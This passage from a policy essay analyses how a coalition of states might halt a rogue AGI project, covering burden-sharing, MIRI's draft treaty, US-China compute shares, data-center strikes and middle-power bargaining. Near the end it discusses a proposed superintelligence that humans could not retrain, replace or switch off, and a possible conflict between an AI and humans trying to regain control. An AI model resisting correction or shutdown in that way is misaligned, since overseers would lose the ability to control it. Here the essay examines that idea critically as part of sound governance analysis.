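The MIRI Technical Governance Team points to a worse outcome. States that have their own AI hardware may abandon the agreement and join the race if they are not certain that anyone can stop an outside project. B may therefore wait for A to act at first, then try to build AGI before X does.

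### How long B can afford to wait

Suppose A and B could each attack X, with a 50 percent chance of the attack working. B would lose 50 by attacking and 1,000 if X succeeded. X has a 2 percent chance of succeeding each month, and B thinks there is a 30 percent chance that A will attack within the month.

If B puts off its own attack for a month, it saves about 15 on average, because A may attack first. It loses about 9, because X may succeed before anyone attacks, so waiting is slightly better. If X's chance of succeeding each month were 4 percent, waiting would save about 14 and lose 18, so B would do better to attack immediately.

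B faces the same choice a month later, and if nothing has changed, it will wait again. If A is also waiting for B, X has about a 22 percent chance of succeeding within a year, even though each delay looked sensible. As the months pass without an attack, B should become less sure that A will act. But A can always say that it is still preparing, and B has a reason to believe it.

Waiting is therefore safe only if X advances slowly or B can count on a clear warning. Scher and colleagues say that the field has no reliable way to predict when AI systems will develop dangerous capabilities. They conclude that governments should set cautious limits early, because governments that don't might pass the dangerous point without knowing it. B can't predict that point either, so it can justify waiting only if it thinks the danger is still far away.

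Their draft agreement tries to solve this with a fixed limit. It bans any training run that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, and treats unauthorized development beyond the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. Members could then agree that X had broken the rules without agreeing on how close it was to success. However, Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limit below the level at which they expect AI to be dangerous, so B could accept that X had crossed it and still argue that there was plenty of time.

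### Whether hosting data centers makes a partner a target

B may hope that X's owner will retaliate only against A. In 2026, however, Iran attacked the Gulf states even though they had refused to help attack it. Its targets included data centers, so a partner might be at risk because of the computers it hosts.

At the start of March, Iranian strikes damaged three Amazon Web Services sites, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. The damage disrupted banking, payments and delivery apps across the region, according to Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*. The strikes therefore also harmed people in the host countries. Iran's Fars News Agency said that Iran had deliberately struck the Bahrain site because such centers support the enemy's military and intelligence work. But Amazon said that the two Emirati sites took direct hits while a nearby explosion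 damaged the one in Bahrain, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

On March 31 Iran's Revolutionary Guard threatened the facilities of 18 technology companies that it accused of helping to target Iranians for assassination. IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* describes all 18 as American, but w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* names G42, an Emirati company, among them. A host country's own firms may therefore become targets along with the foreign firms it hosts.

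Iran was also hitting American bases and civilian sites in the Emirates and Bahrain, so this doesn't show that it attacked them because they hosted data centers. The data centers may only have given it more targets. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) supports the narrower point that such sites are hard to hide and easy to disable, for example by destroying their cooling systems or transformers. But it focuses mainly on the risks to the United States, and it leaves the likelihood and severity of different threats to later papers. It is unclear whether hosting data centers would draw an attack on a country that had otherwise stayed out of a conflict.

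If B hosts A's data centers and X's owner would hit them anyway, B has less to gain by staying out. If B instead hosted some of X's computers, the attack would come from A, and B could prevent it by cutting off their power. That might do as much to stop X as an air raid, at far less risk of war, so a host could be one of the coalition's most valuable members. But B would lose a large investment and anger X's owner. Brookings expects that host countries could gain leverage over the United States in this way, and that Washington might take on new commitments to defend AI sites abroad. If X were American, B might be giving up such a commitment by closing the site.

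### Free riding under MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues want their agreement to reward states for joining and penalize them for staying out. Its main provisions affect the cost of joining and a member's marginal contribution differently:

| Provision | Cost of joining | Marginal contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Only members may run large clusters of AI chips, under supervision | Lower, because members keep a benefit that outsiders lose | Little change |
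| Members normally refuse to sell AI chips or the equipment for making them to outsiders | Lower for states that need chips, higher for states that sell them | Large for a supplier that X cannot replace |
| Members may not fund, host, teach or otherwise assist banned research anywhere | Somewhat higher, because members give up research | Large for a country whose researchers X needs |
| Members may sabotage or attack forbidden projects, and other members promise not to punish them for it | Slightly lower for an attacker | Little change |

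The supervised chips give B a good reason to sign but no reason to fight. B could join, use its chips, obey every export rule and still leave the attack to A. Under the draft, each member "assists, or does not impede" reasonable efforts to stop outsiders, so B would meet this obligation by not impeding A. The promise not to punish an attacker binds only members, so it doesn't prevent retaliation by X's owner, which is likely to be B's main worry.

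Spying on outsiders is also voluntary. Scher and colleagues think a duty to spy is unnecessary, because superintelligence would threaten every member, giving them all a strong incentive to watch for it. By Olson and Zeckhauser's argument, though, the other members may still leave the spying to D. They all want to know what X is doing, but they can save their money if D's spies will find out and share what they learn.

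The export controls and the ban on assistance do more to prevent buck-passing, since one member that breaks them can undo the efforts of the rest. Only C makes certain machines, so it cannot leave it to A to withhold them. These controls could also slow X down and leave A with fewer chips to destroy. But if A could then carry out the attack alone, the others would have even less reason to join. The coalition would be safer overall, but it would leave more of the fighting to A.

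The draft also puts most of the financial burden on the largest members. Only members of its Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would fund the regular budget. The MIRI Technical Governance Team explains that monitoring outsiders is expensive, which could deter small countries from joining. It wants the founders to do much of this work early on, when there are the most outsiders to watch. This is a sensible way to recruit members, but it leaves the burden unequal.

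The rules on withdrawal might at least make it harder for A to threaten to race. A state that leaves must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, give up or disable its large AI clusters and chip-making equipment. If it then tried to build superintelligence, the remaining members could attack it. Scher and colleagues concede that such barriers can fail, as when North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built weapons despite sanctions. It would be even harder to hold a superpower to its promise.

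Olson and Zeckhauser proposed that allies agree in advance to pay fixed percentages of any additional cost. NATO already did this for shared facilities such as pipelines and supply depots, and its smaller members tended to spend a larger share of their income on these than the bigger ones. Cost sharing was only part of the reason, because the facilities were in continental Europe and brought money to their host countries.

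A restraint coalition could adopt a similar rule for sabotage and for repairing the damage from retaliation. A would then have less reason to resent acting for everyone, and B would have to pay its share even if it took no part. But B can't take on a share of the deaths in A's cities, so the rule would help much more with a cyberattack than with bombing a nuclear power.

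## What changes if only the United States and China matter

Rules for sharing burdens help a coalition only if several of its members matter. The United States and China build nearly all of the most advanced AI, and Christensen and Snyder expected neither chain-ganging nor buck-passing in a world with two dominant powers. Their reasoning applies to AI only if neither country depends on a small state for its survival and no small state can stop either country's AI program. A country could be far ahead in AI and still meet neither condition.

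### Close in models, far apart in chips

The best American and Chinese models are close in quality. According to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026), a summary of its yearly survey of AI, the top American model led the top Chinese one by only 2.7 percent in March 2026. Other countries are far behind. Dror Poleg, who charts data from the research group Epoch AI, finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the computing power used to train the frontier models in Epoch's database.

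The two countries' supplies of computing power are much less equal. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself.

Estimates of China's share of AI chips depend on what they count. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips make up roughly a third of China's total, so including them would raise the share to around 8 percent.

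Private investment is even more lopsided. The Next Web (2026) reports private investment of $285.9 billion in the United States in 2025, 23 times China's $12.4 billion. However, these figures exclude Chinese government spending.

If the United States has 72 percent of the computing power and China has 10 percent, all other countries together have about 18 percent, more than China has. But dozens of governments would have to act together to use it, so they don't amount to a third great power. Germany, Japan and France used to be leaders in supercomputing, but by May 2025 they played only marginal roles in AI computing, according to Epoch AI's *AI supercomputers performance share by country*.

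For a restraint coalition, China counts as a second great power in AI if it could build AGI soon after the United States or stop the United States from building it, even though the United States is the only great power by chips alone. The small gap between Chinese and American models suggests that China could follow quickly, and its spies and nuclear weapons make it one of the few states that could seriously threaten an American project.

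China may not keep up with the United States. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, the figure could be around 1 percent by 2028. If Chinese leaders expected to fall that far behind and thought AGI would be decisive, they would have a strong reason to seek a halt, or to attack, while they still could.

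### Small states that a superpower can't replace

Unlike the Cold War superpowers, which could make their own most important weapons, neither the United States nor China can make the most advanced AI chips without foreign help. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and it needs machines from the Dutch company ASML. Epoch AI finds that the main limit on the output of China's Huawei is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips quickly enough to keep them busy. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its entire domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

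Waltz's condition that a superpower can do without its small allies therefore fails for chips, but how badly it fails depends on when leaders expect AGI. Stanford HAI reports that the world's AI computing power has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If an AI project planned to keep growing its computing power at this rate but its supply of new chips stopped today, it would have about 74 percent of the planned amount after three months and only 9 percent after two years.

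A superpower that is racing to AGI and expects to need several more years thus depends on Taiwan somewhat as Germany depended on Austria-Hungary. Taiwan might drag it into a war, even one that Taiwan's own government had provoked. A superpower that expected AGI within three months could more easily accept losing Taiwan, because it would already have most of the chips it needed. Belief in a decisive advantage would therefore make this kind of chain-ganging more likely only if leaders thought AGI was still some way off.

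A restraint coalition is in a different position because it wants less AI. If a war destroyed TSMC's factories, AI development would slow everywhere, which might suit the coalition. But the coalition could not let X's owner capture the factories intact. It would have to defend Taiwan or be ready to disable the factories itself, and Taiwan's government would have good reason to distrust an ally planning to disable them.

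A supplier that relied on a superpower for protection could also follow it into a war. In practice, suppliers have been careful about how much they promise. In June 2026 the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to coordinate the supply chains for chips and AI. Gore-Langton (2026) reports in *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* that Dutch officials were lobbying Washington that same week against a bill that would let the United States block ASML from selling some of its machines to China. Martindale (2026) identifies the bill as the MATCH Act in *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance in key win*.

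Pax Silica commits its members to very little. The European Commission confirmed that the declaration is not legally binding, according to *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. France still objected to it as an attempt to "colonize Europe." An agreement this loose could hardly drag the Netherlands into a war, but it also wouldn't stop the Dutch from leaving enforcement to someone else.

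Washington has weakened its case for asking suppliers to limit sales to China. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that an American rule from January 2026 could allow exports of up to one million advanced chips to China. That would be more than Epoch AI's median estimate of all the chips smuggled there through 2025, the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s. Dutch officials may reasonably wonder why ASML should give up Chinese customers while Nvidia can keep some of its own.

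### Leaving the fight to a regional ally

Some scholars dispute the claim that superpowers can't pass the buck. In a master's thesis, *Buck-passing*, Wen (2022) argues that the Soviet Union passed the buck to China in the Korean War. North Korea had invaded the South in June 1950 with Soviet approval. When American forces pushed into the North that autumn, the Soviet Union asked China to send troops but refused to send its own.

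Chinese leaders were divided. They first declined, then agreed on October 8, and changed their minds again on October 12 after learning that the Soviet Union would not provide air cover. Mao Zedong persuaded them to go ahead anyway. China fought the United States, and the Soviet Union benefited.

Wen attributes this to two conditions. All three governments wanted to keep the war limited, which gave China a chance against a superpower it could not have defeated in an all-out war. China also had more at stake than the Soviet Union, which could tolerate an American occupation of all of Korea. For China, that occupation would have put American forces on the border of its industrial northeast.

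Christensen and Snyder could reply that Stalin acted as they thought a superpower should, helping a small ally only in proportion to how much losing that ally would hurt it. So the disagreement is partly about what counts as buck-passing. But the case shows that a superpower can leave a fight to a weaker partner that has more to lose.

It is a poor guide to what a superpower would do about a rival's AGI. If Chinese leaders believed that an American AGI would give the United States lasting control over China, they would have as much at stake as anyone and could not accept that outcome. Wen also thinks a direct, imminent and dreadful threat prevents buck-passing. A superpower would be more likely to pass the buck if the project were in a smaller country and still seemed far from success, particularly if a regional ally could stop it with a cyberattack.

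The weaker allies may pass the buck too. Richey (2020), in *Buck-passing, Chain-ganging and Alliances in the Multipolar Indo-Asia-Pacific*, applied the 1990 theory to American allies in Asia. Richey expects the rivalry between the United States and China to make it harder for these allies to hedge by staying on good terms with both. In a conflict, they would be more likely to pass the buck than to chain-gang, because defense has the advantage in the region.

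That argument assumes the region is multipolar, but Foreign Affairs' *Asia Has No Hegemon* argues that Asia is bipolar. If so, the theory gives no reason to expect the United States or China to make either error. Japan or Australia could still hope that the United States would do most of the fighting, as smaller NATO members did during the Cold War.

A bigger problem with applying the prediction to AGI is that it depends on attack being difficult in Asia. The seas that protect an island from invasion would not slow project X. An ally that planned to stay out of a war over Taiwan might therefore still hurry to join an attack on X if it thought the attack would otherwise fail.

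### Siding with a leader

States that can't compete with a leader may join it. *After Hedging*, a study of Australia, New Zealand, Singapore and Thailand, lists siding with a rising power as one strategy open to such states, along with hedging, balancing and buck-passing. Schweller (1994) argued in *Bandwagoning for Profit* that states often side with the stronger power because they hope to gain something, not only out of fear. With AI, a state might want access to the leader's models now and good treatment after it wins.

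The United Arab Emirates has benefited from siding with the United States. It gave up hopes of full technological independence in exchange for advanced American models and investment in data centers. Chatham House says the country used its money, energy and location to get good terms, and calls it a valued partner, "not a vassal state." But the Emirates can bargain because it has things that the United States wants today.

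A decisive advantage would remove that bargaining power. This is the main weakness of the "Vassal's Wager," a middle power's bet on a superpower patron. According to *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, the middle power would have "absolutely no recourse" against its patron even if everything else went well.

In this bargain, the weaker state supplies chips, bases and diplomatic support before its patron wins, but the patron has to keep most of its promises afterward, when it no longer needs that help. Ordinarily, a cheated ally can turn to its patron's rivals. If a decisive advantage replaced anarchy with hierarchy, as Rendall and colleagues think it could, no rival would be strong enough to help.

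Forethought, a research organization, advises middle powers such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to help the United States against China in return for guaranteed access to frontier AI. It says they should host data centers, invest in AI companies, and be willing to supply China if the United States refuses. Otherwise, Washington would have little reason to take their threats to leave seriously.

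The plan allows for the possibility that the United States will eventually be strong enough to do without its allies. The allies could therefore demand kill switches, which would let them destroy American data centers if Washington cut off their access to AI. But an ally could also use a kill switch to stop an American AGI project altogether, which would make the switches very valuable to a restraint coalition and give Washington a strong reason to refuse the demand.

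The allies would also ask for a superintelligence designed to refuse any order to crush them. Forethought concedes that this would bind the United States only if Americans could not retrain the AI, replace it or switch it off, which would mean permanently handing it military and political power. Other countries would find this hard to verify, because they would need to know whether the AI would win a conflict with humans trying to regain control.

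Leicht is much more doubtful that middle powers can influence how American companies develop AI. He points to the repeated delays in enforcing the European Union's AI Act, and he expects companies to ask the American government for help if they find a foreign rule too burdensome. He sees no way that Washington would let another country dictate what it does on AI.

Forethought and Leicht disagree less than this suggests. Most of Leicht's examples are laws and treaties, which the United States can resist or ignore, while Forethought relies on things the United States needs. Leicht accepts that countries in the chip supply chain have real leverage. Under Forethought's plan, these countries would only threaten to use it, but the threat may be hard to believe because carrying it out would ruin their own economies.

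Leicht would prefer middle powers to develop AI themselves. Tom Reed, introducing an interview with Leicht, puts the cost of frontier models for a group of allied democracies at about $500 billion over four years. That is about $125 billion a year, less than half of what private investors put into American AI in 2025. Forethought advises against trying, because catching up would be very hard. A restraint coalition would also object that its own members would be starting a new project for it to stop.

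In the example of project X, B might side with X's owner for reasons that have little to do with trust. Suppose A alone has a 30 percent chance of stopping X, and a 50 percent chance with B's help. B would lose 1,000 if X succeeded and 50 by joining A's attack. Joining therefore saves B 150 on average.

Suppose that X's owner promises to treat its early supporters well, so that B would lose only 400 if X succeeded, and that B's support does not affect X's chances. If B sides with X's owner, X has a 70 percent chance of succeeding, and a promise certain to hold would reduce B's expected loss by 420. B does better to accept if it thinks the promise is more than 36 percent likely to hold, so it could desert the coalition even if it believed that X's owner would probably betray it.

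The danger of losing control of AI makes the offer less attractive. If X's owner had a 50 percent chance of losing control of a successful AGI, and B would then lose the full 1,000, the owner's promise would have to be more than 71 percent reliable. To keep its members from defecting, a coalition may therefore do better to persuade them that nobody could control X than that X's owner is wicked.

### A coalition led by both

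MIRI hopes the United States and China will lead the coalition together. Its essay *The Coalition* compares this to wartime alliances between rivals. Athens and Sparta suspended their rivalry to fight Persia, and Winston Churchill, a lifelong anti-communist, offered the Soviet Union his support when Germany invaded it in June 1941.

Such coalitions exist to defeat a threat, whereas NATO exists mainly to deter one. MIRI thinks the threat of superintelligence requires a coalition meant to defeat it, because some powerful governments or companies may want superintelligence too badly to be deterred.

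MIRI's list includes only alliances that formed, which makes cooperation between rivals look easier than it is. Britain, France and the Soviet Union had reason to fear Germany in 1938, but they did not unite against it. Churchill and Stalin became allies only after Germany had attacked both their countries. With an AGI project, there might be no comparable proof of danger until it was too late to stop it.

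By MIRI's dates, none of the seven alliances lasted more than ten years, but MIRI says a halt to AI might have to last for decades.

The most important difference is that these alliances fought an outside enemy. MIRI acknowledges that superintelligence is not an external threat the way a hostile state is, but suggests people could think of it as a hostile "country of geniuses in a data center." That data center would probably be in the United States or China, or belong to a company from one of them. Each leader of the coalition would therefore be responsible for enforcing the halt and also be among the most likely to break it.

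In 1914 and 1938, by contrast, the doubtful partner and the threat were different countries. Before 1914, France worried that Russia might not help it against Germany. In 1938, Britain and France could suspect that Stalin wanted to stay out of a war, but they needed his help against Germany.

If one of the two leaders broke the agreement, the logic of bipolarity would mostly apply. If China discovered a secret American AGI project, for example, it could not count on anyone else to stop the project, so it would have to act itself or accept the result. It would also have no equally strong ally to drag it into a war, because its only equal in the coalition would be the state it was trying to stop.

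If a small outsider ran project X, the United States and China could still each leave the other to stop it. The danger is smaller with two states than with five. In the volunteer's dilemma, if attacking is half as bad for each state as letting X succeed, two states both stand aside 25 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent for all five members of a larger coalition. The outsider might also be an ally of one of the two powers, which would then have to choose between its ally and the agreement.

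The United States could cheat more easily than China could. Suppose a forbidden project needed a tenth of the world's AI computing power. By Epoch AI's figures, the United States would have to divert about 14 percent of its computing power, while China would have to divert all of its own. China would therefore have good reason to insist that the United States give up many of its chips before the halt began, and the United States would have more to lose by agreeing.

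Roussel and colleagues describe several situations that two such states might face. In one, both would rather pause together than race, but each fears that the other will race while it pauses. Reliable inspections might be enough to solve that problem. In another, which they call preemption, a race is the only stable outcome, even if both states recognize that it will probably end in catastrophe, because each fears the catastrophe less than it fears letting its rival get ahead.

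The two leaders might also disagree about why they had stopped. MIRI imagines that one is fairly confident that superintelligence would kill everyone, while the other has only enough doubt to hesitate. If the more doubtful government later came to think that it could control a superintelligence, it would have the scientists and chips to build one, and the coalition would already have shut down most of that government's competitors.

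Wartime allies often plan for peace before they have won. MIRI gives the example of the Bretton Woods conference in 1944, where the Allies designed a new international financial system. The United States and China would similarly have to agree on how to end the halt, since MIRI wants it to last only until people can build superintelligence safely. If they still believed that the first to build it would dominate the other, each would have reason to spend the halt preparing to restart faster than its partner.
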